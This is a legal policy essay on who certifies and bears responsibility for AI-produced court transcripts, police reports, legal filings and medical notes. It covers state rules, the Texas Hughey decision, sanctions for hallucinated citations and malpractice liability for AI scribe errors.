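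Even so, Michigan allows the use of uncertified transcripts in some cases. A lawyer who objects to a reporter's lack of certification must do so at the start of the hearing or deposition. Otherwise the objection is lost, and the parties can use the transcript for any purpose the rules allow. Poor litigants with lawyers from nonprofit legal aid programs may also have uncertified people transcribe recorded depositions.

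Florida gives its local courts more discretion. Under *Rule 2.535. Court Reporting*, the chief judge of a circuit may authorize electronic recording of proceedings that would otherwise need a court reporter, including depositions. Court reporters or transcriptionists approved under the court's own standards for certification and training then produce the text. The transcriptionist doesn't have to have been in the room, but is still an officer of the court while doing this work. In trials where the state seeks the death penalty, however, the circuit's plan must prohibit digital court reporting.

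Under a committee note to the Florida rule, when a proceeding has both an electronic recording and a court reporter's written transcript, the transcript is the official record "to the exclusion of all electronic records." This definition does not control what counts as the record on appeal, but it makes the transcriber's check more important, because an uncaught mistake enters the official record even if the audio is correct.

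The Michigan and Florida rules do not mention AI. A certified recorder in Michigan who corrects a machine draft against the audio could reasonably say that she prepared the transcript, but a software company that sent out the same draft with no certified person behind it could not. A certified person who adds her number to a draft she has barely read falls between these cases. She meets the licensing requirement, and the rule does not specify how closely she must compare the text with the recording.

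### Minnesota's bill on AI court records

A draft bill in the Minnesota Legislature, *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records*, would have prohibited using AI output as the sole basis for an official court record. A qualified court reporter would have to monitor the output live or review it afterwards, verify that it matched the spoken words, and certify the result. The certificate would name the AI tool and attest that the reporter had carried out the oversight. The court would also keep a record of who checked the output and how.

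That last duty goes beyond what CMS requires of hospitals, which need a way for doctors to verify their notes but don't have to record how each doctor did it. With such records, a court could tell whether a reporter replayed the whole hearing or only a few minutes of it. The draft would also have kept AI out of official records until the state supreme court adopted policies for human oversight.

Some of the drafting is less careful. The reporter would have to verify the "context, and intent" of the proceedings as well as the words, although verbatim reporters normally avoid interpreting what speakers meant. If the human-verified record differed from an AI-generated "output, transcript, or recording," the human version would prevail. If a court applied this clause to the underlying audio, a reporter's mistake would prevail over the recording, even though the recording is the best evidence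 of the mistake.

Legislators introduced the measure too late for it to go far. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5155* (2026) lists its introduction in the House on May 16, 2026, and its referral to the judiciary committee, with no later action. The introduced text, *Court Record; Human Oversight*, would have added a new section to the state's court statutes. FastDemocracy's *SF 5303* (2026) shows that the Senate version went to committee the same day and advanced no further. Minnesota's constitution required the regular session to end by May 18, which left the committees two days. The bill will lapse when the current legislature's term ends in January 2027, the month it was to take effect.

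### In re Hughey

Texas already had a broad statute on depositions. The *Certification of Reporters* section of the Texas Government Code bars anyone from doing shorthand reporting in the state without certification from the state supreme court, except apprentices and provisional reporters, who hold their own certifications. Subsection (f) requires a certified shorthand reporter to report "all depositions conducted in this state," with a few exceptions. Another section, *Employment of Noncertified Person for Shorthand Reporting*, lets an uncertified person report a deposition if she swears, or the parties agree on the record, that no certified reporter is available.

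Companies were selling AI deposition services in Texas despite this wording. In *Court Reporters Say Texas Judicial Branch Certification Commission 'Turns a Blind Eye'*, Torralva (2024) reported that the state's court reporters accused their regulator of letting these companies break the law. One reporter, Jo Holmgren, had taken the commission to court.

The case that reached the state supreme court began when Patrick Hughey sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. His lawyer arranged a deposition of the company's representative, Ms. Redd. According to Chief Justice Blacklock in *In re Patrick Hughey*, Reddico received notice that the deposition would be non-stenographic and would use a company called Skribe.ai. Reddico could have brought its own stenographer but did not. On January 29, 2025, Hughey's lawyer recorded the session on Zoom. A notary swore in Ms. Redd and announced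 that the parties had agreed to Skribe's terms of service. Skribe made a transcript from the video, using speech-to-text software and a transcriptionist who was not a certified reporter. Ms. Redd reviewed it, made some corrections and certified that it was accurate.

When Hughey's lawyer scheduled three more depositions in the same way, Reddico asked the trial court to stop them and bar the first transcript. Reddico relied mainly on the Government Code and did not claim the transcript contained any errors. Hughey relied on Rule 203.6(a) of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows parties to use a written transcription of a non-stenographic recording "to the same extent as a deposition taken by stenographic means." The trial judge sided with Reddico.

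Hughey asked for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring a judge to correct a clear error that an ordinary appeal could not fix. The Texas Court of Appeals at Beaumont refused in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025). It reasoned that he had lost little, since he could still play the video to the jury and had time in the two months before trial to hire a certified reporter to transcribe it.

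Earlier Texas authority gave some support to both sides. In *Burr v. Shannon* (Pope, 1980), the state supreme court allowed a tenant's lawyer to tape a landlord's deposition and have the lawyer's own secretary, a notary, type it, because the certification law of the time exempted full-time employees of a party's lawyer. (Federal Rule 28 would have disqualified the secretary from serving as the officer.) The court's reasoning did not cover an outside company like Skribe.

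In 1993, the legislature required that a certified reporter record all depositions. Two years later, the state attorney general concluded that this requirement overrode a court rule that let parties skip the stenographic transcript, according to a summary in Ezel's *TX DM-0339*. Under this reading, anyone could videotape a deposition, but only if a certified reporter also recorded it.

The supreme court ruled for Hughey. Blacklock wrote that no statute or rule requires or forbids a particular way of transcribing a non-stenographic deposition, so lawyers may use "any reliable means of their choosing." He acknowledged that subsection (f) seems at first glance even broader than Reddico claimed. Read literally, it would require a certified reporter at every deposition, but Reddico accepted that parties could use video without one and objected only to the written transcript. The Government Code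 also defines shorthand reporting as making a verbatim record with written symbols or by oral stenography, which does not describe what Skribe did.

The court rejected the lower court's view that Hughey could wait to appeal. If he had obeyed the order and paid for new transcripts, the dispute would have ended and he would have had nothing to appeal. The justices noted that either side could have saved money by conceding a point that hardly mattered to the lawsuit. They took the case because the question kept recurring across the state. Trade groups for stenographers and electronic reporters, several large deposition companies and associations of trial lawyers filed briefs or letters.

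The court did not decide whether Skribe's method is reliable, or even whether "A.I." is an accurate name for it. Complaints about the accuracy of Ms. Redd's transcript belong in the trial court, where judges will have to decide how many errors, or what kind, make a transcript unreliable. Word error rate would be a poor test, since it counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "um."

The decision also concerns depositions rather than hearings, and official court reporters in Texas must still be certified under the Government Code. Because the court was interpreting existing law, the legislature could still require certified transcripts by passing a clearer statute.

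### The checks that remained

At the October 2026 oral argument, the justices pointed to multiple safeguards for accuracy, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*. Several people were involved between Skribe's software and the courtroom, but each could catch only some kinds of error.

The notary could confirm that Ms. Redd was the witness and had taken the oath, but the notary's part was finished before Skribe produced any text. The transcriptionist worked on the text and was probably best placed to fix ordinary recognition errors. But she had no state certification to lose, and her company's customer was the lawyer for one side.

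Ms. Redd's review was more valuable than a witness's review often is because she represented Reddico, the side that later tried to exclude the transcript she had certified. If Hughey's lawyer had slanted the text, she would have had good reason to object. The check would be weaker if the witness were friendly to the side that ordered the transcript, or never asked to read it.

Hughey's lawyer could face severe sanctions from the court and the state bar for intentionally or recklessly using a transcript with material errors. The threat of sanctions should deter a lawyer from doctoring the text or ignoring obvious warnings, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes that nobody notices, which are the usual problem with speech recognition.

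Finally, the opposing party can go to the judge. Under Rule 203.6(a), a judge who finds good cause may order a certified reporter to redo the transcript. The court held that using software is not good cause in itself. The objector has to show that the method or the transcript is unreliable.

Texas therefore now requires a certified reporter only if someone shows a problem with the transcript. Under Reddico's reading, a licensed person would have had to prepare every transcript before a party could use it, and the parties would have paid for that work even when they agreed on every word. Waiting for a challenge makes sense for most depositions, because opposing counsel heard the testimony and can replay any line that looks wrong.

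The arrangement is harder to defend when the opponent has no lawyer or lacks the time or money for hours of listening. Under section 753(b), the federal rule for court hearings, the challenger has to prove an error because a neutral person has already certified the transcript, but a challenger in Texas now carries a similar burden even if no neutral person has vouched for the text. The court answers that lawyers and witnesses have their own reasons to get it right, and nobody had found an error in *Hughey*. However, one case is weak evidence about the thousands of depositions that the ruling will affect.

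### The reporters' case and the recording firms' case

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), which represents stenographers, had taken the opposite position earlier in the year. Its board adopted a statement on AI on February 24, 2026, according to The JCR's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026). The statement, in NCRA's *Policies and Procedures Manual*, accepts AI as a supplemental tool but holds that it "cannot replace a trained, certified, impartial human court reporter" in creating, preserving and certifying the official record. The association wants the record to come directly from the reporter's own work. A reporter who only corrects a machine's draft might not meet that standard, even if she listened to every word.

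The best argument in NCRA's *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is that a stenographer is a firsthand witness who can certify what she heard. She can also stop two people who are talking at once, or ask a witness to repeat a mumbled answer. Someone who reviews a recording the next day can do neither, and cannot restore testimony that the recording missed. The white paper cites a family lawyer, Melissa Buchman, who wrote that she lost a domestic violence case because a digital recording had failed to capture 55 pages of testimony.

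The association also argues that a court can subpoena a reporter in the United States to explain her transcript but may be unable to subpoena a transcriber overseas. This is a good reason to know who made a transcript and where, but it doesn't justify insisting on shorthand, since a court can summon a local transcriber just as easily.

Some of the white paper's other points are weaker. It warns that speech recognition works worse for Black speakers, citing a Stanford study in which the systems made more than 40 errors per 100 words for Black men. This is a serious concern in courts that try many Black defendants, but the study tested products from before 2020, so its figures do not describe current systems. The paper also contends that a transcript does not comply with Federal Rule 80 if it was made by anyone other than the person who recorded the proceeding. As the paper quotes it, the rule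 provides that a party *may* prove "stenographically reported testimony" with the reporter's certified transcript. It does not forbid other kinds of proof, and section 753(b) expressly allows electronic recording.

Firms that sell recording systems answer that a record is more trustworthy when people can check it themselves. For The Record, which makes courtroom recording software, told the ABA Journal that its draft transcripts link the text to the audio and video. A lawyer who doubts an answer can play that moment and hear the tone of voice, which no transcript preserves. The "whereupon" case supports the firm's argument because, although the reporter found his own mistake, the defendants had to accept his word for what the notes meant.

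Linking every sentence to the recording makes checking faster, but it works only if someone plays the recording, and readers have little reason to click on a wrong sentence that reads fluently. Microphones matter too. For The Record names audio quality and speech recognition quality as the two pillars of an accurate court record. In its more recent marketing, the company presents speech-to-text as a way to make the official record searchable and easier to manage, and acknowledges that the technology raises questions of governance and trust.

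Digital reporters are a middle option. They attend the proceeding, monitor the sound and note who is speaking, and a transcriber later works from the recording. The reporter can interrupt when the audio fails, and anyone who doubts the transcript can check it against the recording. Michigan already certifies electronic recorders as well as stenographers, so a state can allow this kind of work and still require certification. Digital reporting is also practical for courts that cannot find enough stenographers.

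In March 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to study speech-to-text in the federal courts, which may eventually give both sides better evidence. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bipartisan Bill with Sens. Wicker, Welch* (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2026), a task force would examine the technology's costs, its effect on the accuracy of court records, and its consequences for litigants' constitutional rights. FedScoop reported that the judiciary would have to set up the 15-member group, which would also make recommendations. Its findings would be due 18 months after it formed. NCRA supports the bill.

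### England and Wales, and Kerala

The Crown Court in England and Wales routinely records its hearings, and private companies transcribe them on request. The certificate of accuracy at the end of a transcript is often in the company's name rather than an individual's, so a reader may not know who listened to the recording.

HM Courts & Tribunals Service is to pilot AI transcription. The Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales welcomed the pilot as a way to give victims and their families better access to what was said in court. Many of them want to read a judge's remarks or follow a hearing they could not attend, and a draft with a few errors may serve them well. An appeal court deciding whether a judge misdirected a jury needs a more reliable transcript. The service could meet both needs by releasing AI drafts as unofficial copies and reserving a company's certificate for transcripts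 that a court will rely on.

The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala has gone further. It told trial courts to use a speech-to-text tool, Adalat.AI, from November 2025 to take down witnesses' evidence at trial. Under Indian criminal procedure, the court has the written evidence read over to the witness, who can ask for corrections, and the presiding judge, who heard the testimony, signs it. Unlike a stenographer or transcription company, this judge will also decide the case in most criminal trials in India.

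## Signatures on reports and filings drafted from recordings

Police reports and court briefs often draw on recordings too, but their writers select, summarize and add things that were not recorded. One officer or lawyer then signs the result. California and Utah have passed laws about police reports that software drafts from body-camera audio. The main rules for lawyers are much older than the software. A signature on a federal court filing has long certified that someone made a reasonable check.

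### How body-camera audio becomes a police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced a report-writing tool called Draft One in April 2024. The company built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform, according to Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports*. KVPR (2025), a public radio station in California, reported that police in Fresno use the tool to transcribe the audio from an officer's camera and summarize it as a draft report, which the officer can edit.

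Draft One works from audio, so, like an AI scribe, it misses whatever nobody says aloud. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, gave this as the reason officers still had to add to the drafts, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the technology.

The microphone also picks up sounds that have nothing to do with the incident. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report said an officer had turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during the police call. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells the story and points out that nobody would approve such a report. Its example of a dangerous error is a report that describes a man going for a gun by saying he reached "into" his waistband, when he actually reached "toward" it.

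SmarterArticles also summarizes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues. They gave 92 police supervisors 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without saying which were which. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, a difference large enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. The ratings are opinions, not error counts, but they suggest that a sergeant's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer signs a bad draft.

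### What California and Utah require

California's Penal Code section 13663, signed into law as Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy under which an AI-drafted report names the program used and states that it was written "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts "are true and correct."

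The agency must keep the software's unedited first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the draft. The trail doesn't have to record how long the officer spent reading the draft, so it wouldn't show if an officer signed after two seconds.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on May 7, 2025, requires a disclaimer on any report or other police record that generative AI helped create. The author must also certify that she "has read and reviewed the report or record for accuracy." The law does not require agencies to keep the draft.

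The two signatures certify slightly different things. If an officer reads a report carefully but misses "into", the statement she signs is still true in Utah, where she certifies that she read the report, but false in California, where she verifies that its facts are correct. Utah's wording is fairer to a careful officer and makes it easier to discipline a careless one, but California's gives the reader a stronger assurance. Neither law sets a fine for signing an unread draft or requires judges to exclude the report, although Utah agencies must warn staff that breaking the policy can lead to discipline.

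Keeping the first draft matters because the finished report doesn't show who wrote each sentence. EFF reviewed public records from agencies that used Draft One and found that readers often could not tell the officer's words from the software's. According to Policing Insight, some police chiefs did not know which reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. With the first draft, a defense lawyer can see whether the officer changed the software's wording, such as "toward" to "into," or left it as it was.

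Under California law, the draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defense lawyer probably could not present the word "toward" as something she had said. The lawyer could still ask her why she changed the word.

The laws also cover different software. California's covers only tools that draft a narrative from camera footage or an officer's dictation, while Utah's covers any generative AI used to create a police record. The difference could matter in a case like the English one described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. An officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with an injured victim's mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place, but the judges said that no officer "should ever prepare a witness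 statement of any kind in this way." Utah's law would probably cover a document like that one, but California's might not, since Copilot had worked from neither camera footage nor dictation.

Both laws remain in force. A Utah bill to amend the 2025 act would have required agencies to post their AI policies publicly, according to the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The state Senate passed it 28 to 0, but the House killed it on March 6, 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records. Many other states have no such law. Three Wyoming police departments were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, SmarterArticles reports, and no state statute required them to disclose its use or keep the drafts.

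### Prosecutors who refused AI-drafted reports

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, took a stricter position before either law existed. Its chief criminal deputy, Daniel Clark, told police agencies in a memo dated September 25, 2024, that the office would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. He cited an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, according to NewsTalk 870. OPB's *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools* (2026) reports that he also objected that Draft One did not track its error rate or how many errors officers had fixed in earlier drafts.

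An error like that can damage more than one case. The officer who signed the report will probably be a witness, and if it puts an absent colleague at the scene, defense counsel can ask what else she signed without reading. A spokesperson for the office told FOX 13 Seattle that it did not want good police work "accidentally spoiled" by a simple AI error (*Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*). In the memo, which GeekWire published, Clark said he hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future.

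California's rule on first drafts answers part of Clark's second objection, since anyone can compare the draft with the signed report and count the officer's corrections. The comparison cannot reveal errors the officer missed, which appear in both versions. An outright ban avoids the problem only if officers obey it, and the Adams study suggests that a prosecutor could not tell from reading a report whether the officer had obeyed the ban.

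### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and similar paper filed in a federal civil case. People without lawyers sign their own. Under Rule 11(b), the signer certifies by presenting the paper that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. She also certifies that she has no improper purpose, such as harassment, in filing it. The law firm Steptoe notes that this responsibility does not pass to a model that drafted the brief.

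The certificate covers the inquiry as well as the result, so a lawyer who checked sensibly and was still wrong has not broken the rule. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer and give her 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can skip that step by ordering her to explain why she should not be sanctioned.

Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Discovery has its own signature requirement in Rule 26(g). A lawyer who signs the initial or pretrial disclosures certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that they are "complete and correct" at that time. A lawyer who signs a discovery request, response or objection certifies that it follows the rules, has a proper purpose and is not unreasonably burdensome. Rule 26(g) has no 21-day grace period, and the judge must impose a sanction if a lawyer breaks the rule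 without substantial justification.

In federal court, a party that plans to present deposition testimony at trial that was not recorded by a stenographer must include a transcript of the relevant parts in its pretrial disclosures. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign those disclosures as complete and correct, including any machine-made transcript. *In re Hughey* let Texas lawyers choose their own method of transcription in state court, but a lawyer who used the same method in a federal case would have to sign for the resulting pages.

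State disciplinary rules apply alongside these court rules. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is advisory, but it is the main national guidance on how disciplinary rules apply to generative AI (GAI). According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the opinion holds that the degree of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

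Under the opinion, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make sure that junior lawyers and other staff know how to follow them. If a paralegal generates a summary and a partner signs a brief that relies on it, the partner can be at fault both for not checking the summary and for not instructing the paralegal.

### When a deposition summary is wrong

Suppose a worker sues after falling from a ladder, and a site manager testifies. When asked whether he inspected the ladder that morning, he answers, "I didn't look at that." The worker's lawyer uses AI to summarize the 180-page transcript, and the summary reads, "Manager inspected the ladder that morning," with a reference to page 112. She copies the sentence into a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the important facts are undisputed.

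The transcript contradicts the sentence, so the lawyer's factual claim lacks the support that Rule 11(b) requires. She would struggle to show that her inquiry was reasonable, because the summary gave her the page number and she could have checked it in a minute. Opinion 512's contract example doesn't help her much either. Testing a tool on a sample may justify using its summaries to decide which testimony to read closely, but it is a weak reason not to check what one witness said before telling a judge, when the lawyer can easily look it up.

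The result may differ if speech recognition made the mistake. Page 112 would then read, "I did look at that," and checking the summary against the transcript would not reveal the error. That check would probably satisfy Rule 11 unless the lawyer had reason for doubt, for instance because she had asked the question herself and remembered the answer, or because the manager had corrected the line when he reviewed the transcript.

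A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. If the manager had said that he glanced at the ladder from the doorway but could not see its feet, a summary that stopped at "glanced at the ladder" would still have an accurate page reference. The lawyer would find the omission only by reading the rest of the answer.

### Sanctions for unchecked text

Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* summarizes a ruling in which a court imposed monetary and educational sanctions on a lawyer who submitted deposition testimony that no witness had given. His client, the plaintiff, had prepared the material with AI, and the lawyer submitted it at the summary judgment stage. The court called his failure to notice "hard to fathom," since he had taken the depositions himself and had copies of the transcripts. The court accepted that AI can be very good at summarizing documents, but the lawyer still had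 a duty to check the output, and he conceded that he had been responsible for reviewing whatever his client prepared.

A California appeals court tied responsibility more explicitly to the signature in December 2025, when it ordered a Los Angeles lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. His opponents said the errors looked like AI hallucinations, but the court did not need to decide whether he had used AI, because "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" either way, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

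The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same approach in *State v. Smith* on December 4, 2026. A defense lawyer had cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that she had not checked them well enough but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the fake cases had come from. Under this approach, judges do not have to investigate a lawyer's software, and they treat an invented quotation the same way whether a chatbot or an associate wrote it.

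When several lawyers work on a brief, reading it may not be enough to catch faulty citations. A 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *Lexos v. Overstock* describes two members of a legal team that filed documents with such citations. One never looked at the filings before they went to the court. The other received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but he did not check the citations because none had caught his attention. A fabricated citation is unlikely to stand out to someone who reads only the brief.

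Penalties vary widely. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, one side's briefs included 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The lawyers then deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were cited to support, which the court called a coverup. Vaquill puts the total penalty at $110,204.38, including fee awards. The median among American cases involving a lawyer and a recorded dollar figure is $3,000. Several courts have written that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly, so part of the penalty is for what the lawyer did after signing.

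Some courts are adding more specific duties. Florida's amended rules require filings to verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Testimony is not a legal authority, so only the general duties would cover the sentence about the ladder.

### Whether sanctions deter

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the signer, and others in her position, from repeating the conduct. The best-known record of how often courts encounter hallucinations in legal filings is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves. In mid-October, Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, including 207 from 2025 and 361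 from 2026 up to then.

On their face, these numbers suggest that sanctions are a weak deterrent. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in the widely reported *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, and the number of cases kept growing for more than two years afterwards. Steptoe says that modest fines did not slow the spread. Even being sanctioned may not stop a lawyer from doing it again. In a Pennsylvania case covered by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the opposing side accused a lawyer of citing a made-up case after a court had already sanctioned him for doing so.

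The count has fallen recently. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Judges had begun to impose heavier penalties by then, which may have deterred some lawyers. But Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, which invent less case law and so would reduce the count even if lawyers were no more careful.

Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The four figures for 2026 total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported five or six new cases a day that month. At that rate, the rest of December would account for fewer than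 100 of the 254 additional cases. Charlotin must have found many of the others months after the courts decided them.

Meanwhile, more people in law are using AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Students don't sign briefs, so the survey is only a rough guide to what lawyers file. The number of cases depends on use and on two other things:

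cases found = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that a court catches and writes about

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* gives only an approximate count of cases, and states that it does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. If AI-assisted filings increased while the number of cases fell, a smaller share of those filings ended up in the database. Lawyers may have checked more, models may have invented less, or courts may have missed more. Calculating an error rate from the database would require the number of AI-assisted filings, which is unknown, and the number of errors courts overlook.

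A fine also deters less when the chance of getting caught is low. If courts caught one unchecked filing in a thousand, an invented rate, a $3,000 fine would average $3 per unchecked filing, far less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. A fine the size of the one in *Couvrette* would average about $110. A rare fine of a few thousand dollars is therefore a weak reason to spend an hour checking, though lawyers also risk their licenses and reputations.

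A better test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups can use the same chatbots, but only lawyers can lose a license. If sanctions against lawyers work, the number of cases involving lawyers should fall faster than the number involving self-represented litigants as the models improve. The published quarterly totals combine the two groups.

The database is an even weaker guide to errors in testimony, because most of its entries concern fake citations. Anyone with access to a legal research service can find out in a few minutes that a case does not exist. But someone has to open the deposition transcript to find out that the site manager never inspected the ladder, and they have to play the recording if speech recognition dropped the "n't."

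## Who pays when a signed document is wrong

A fine punishes a lawyer who signs an unchecked court filing, but a patient who gets the wrong dose of a drug because of an unchecked note needs compensation. To get it, she has to sue someone, prove that they are legally responsible, and collect from them or their insurer. If the note was produced by AI and then signed, she has several possible defendants, and the signature affects the case against each one differently.

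No published court decision has settled who pays for an injury caused by an AI scribe's mistake. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to the tools. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication "that doesn't mean there are zero," since malpractice suits take a long time to move through the courts. For now, lawyers have to rely on general negligence law, product liability law and older cases about human transcribers.

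In an invented case, a doctor tells a patient with diabetes to keep taking 15 units of long-acting insulin each night. The AI scribe's draft has "50 units," and the doctor signs it. Two weeks later, the patient goes into the hospital with pneumonia. The admitting doctor copies the dose from the note, a nurse gives it, and the patient's blood sugar drops so low that she suffers brain damage.

### The doctor who signed

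The claim against the signing doctor is malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. Unutzer writes in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that courts across the United States have recognized a professional duty to prepare competent medical records. The patient would normally need an expert to testify that a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the "50" before signing.

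The signature helps the patient here. It shows that the doctor adopted the text as her own, so she can't blame the error on the software alone. But it doesn't prove that she was careless. A doctor can read a note properly and still miss one digit, and negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. The system's logs may matter more than the signature because they can help show whether she took that care, for example whether she had the note open for three minutes and corrected two other mistakes or had it open for only two seconds.

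Causation is harder to prove, because other people could have caught the error. The admitting doctor could have asked the patient about her dose or called her pharmacy. But 50 units is a normal dose for some patients, so nothing on the page looked wrong. American courts generally hold the first careless person liable if the later mistake was foreseeable, and doctors rely on each other's signed notes every day. A jury might divide the blame between the two doctors.

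Unutzer considers the risk low for any single note, because a serious error has to get past the doctor and then injure someone. The risk adds up over thousands of visits and is higher where patients see many clinicians who rely on earlier notes.

An error in a note can also hurt a doctor in a lawsuit about something else. In *The hidden liability of ambient AI* (Becker's ASC), Dr. Daniels imagines a lawyer asking a doctor why her note says "427 years." She answers that the AI wrote it, and the lawyer asks what else in the note is untrue. The error harmed nobody, but it casts doubt on the record she needs to show that she treated the patient properly.

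Changing what the software wrote has risks too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. It is unclear how far this applies to AI scribes. But if the software had correctly drafted "15 units" and the doctor had changed it to 50, a saved draft would be very damaging evidence.

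### How much checking is reasonable

Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand formula, a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

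Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between what a precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents. Suppose a doctor's time is worth $180 an hour, or $3 a minute. Suppose also that one unread note in 50,000 leads to an injury, with an average loss of $600,000. The expected harm is then $12 per unread note. With invented figures for how many harmful errors each kind of check would catch, the results are:

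| Check | Cost per note | Harmful errors caught | Expected harm prevented | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on doses, allergies and diagnoses | $1.50 | One-third | $4 | Yes |
| 3 minutes on the whole note | $9 | One-half | $6 | No |

On these numbers, the doctor who signed for 50 units was negligent if she skipped even the quick check, but she did not have to read every line. Patients at higher risk can require a full reading. If notes for people on insulin were ten times as likely to lead to an injury, the expected harm would be $120 per note, and the full reading would prevent $60 of it for $9.

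The formula also applies to the clinic. If an alert for unusual changes in dose cost $50,000 a year and covered a million notes, it would cost five cents per note. It would be worth buying if it prevented even 1% of the expected harm, which is 12 cents per note. An organization can often take precautions much more cheaply than its doctors can, because it pays once to cover every doctor.

Nobody has reliable figures for the probability that an unread AI note will injure someone, and jurors rarely do this calculation. Malpractice courts usually ask what competent doctors customarily do, which could protect doctors who skim if most of their colleagues skim too. Hand rejected a similar defense from tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), holding that a whole industry could be negligent for failing to adopt radios. Courts have been more willing to let doctors set their own standard. Hand's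 formula also doesn't exempt doctors from signature rules that require an accurate record, however burdensome it is to check.

### The employer

The patient would probably also sue the doctor's employer under vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence if it is closely connected to the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the patient must first prove the employee's own wrongdoing. The employer may therefore pay the whole award, but only after the doctor is found at fault. Their paper covers English law, and the basic rule is similar in the United States. However, many American doctors are independent contractors. A hospital is not automatically liable for their mistakes, although many states allow a claim if the hospital presented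 the doctor as part of its own staff.

When an employer is sued for vicarious liability, both the employer and the doctor benefit from showing that she checked the note with reasonable care, because the claim against both of them then fails.

The patient can also claim that the clinic itself was negligent, and this claim can succeed even if the doctor was careful. According to Medical Economics (2025), health systems risk liability if they fail to test AI tools, train staff, manage consent or audit the results. In the insulin case, the patient might show that the clinic kept using the scribe without warning anyone after receiving complaints that it confused "fifteen" and "fifty".

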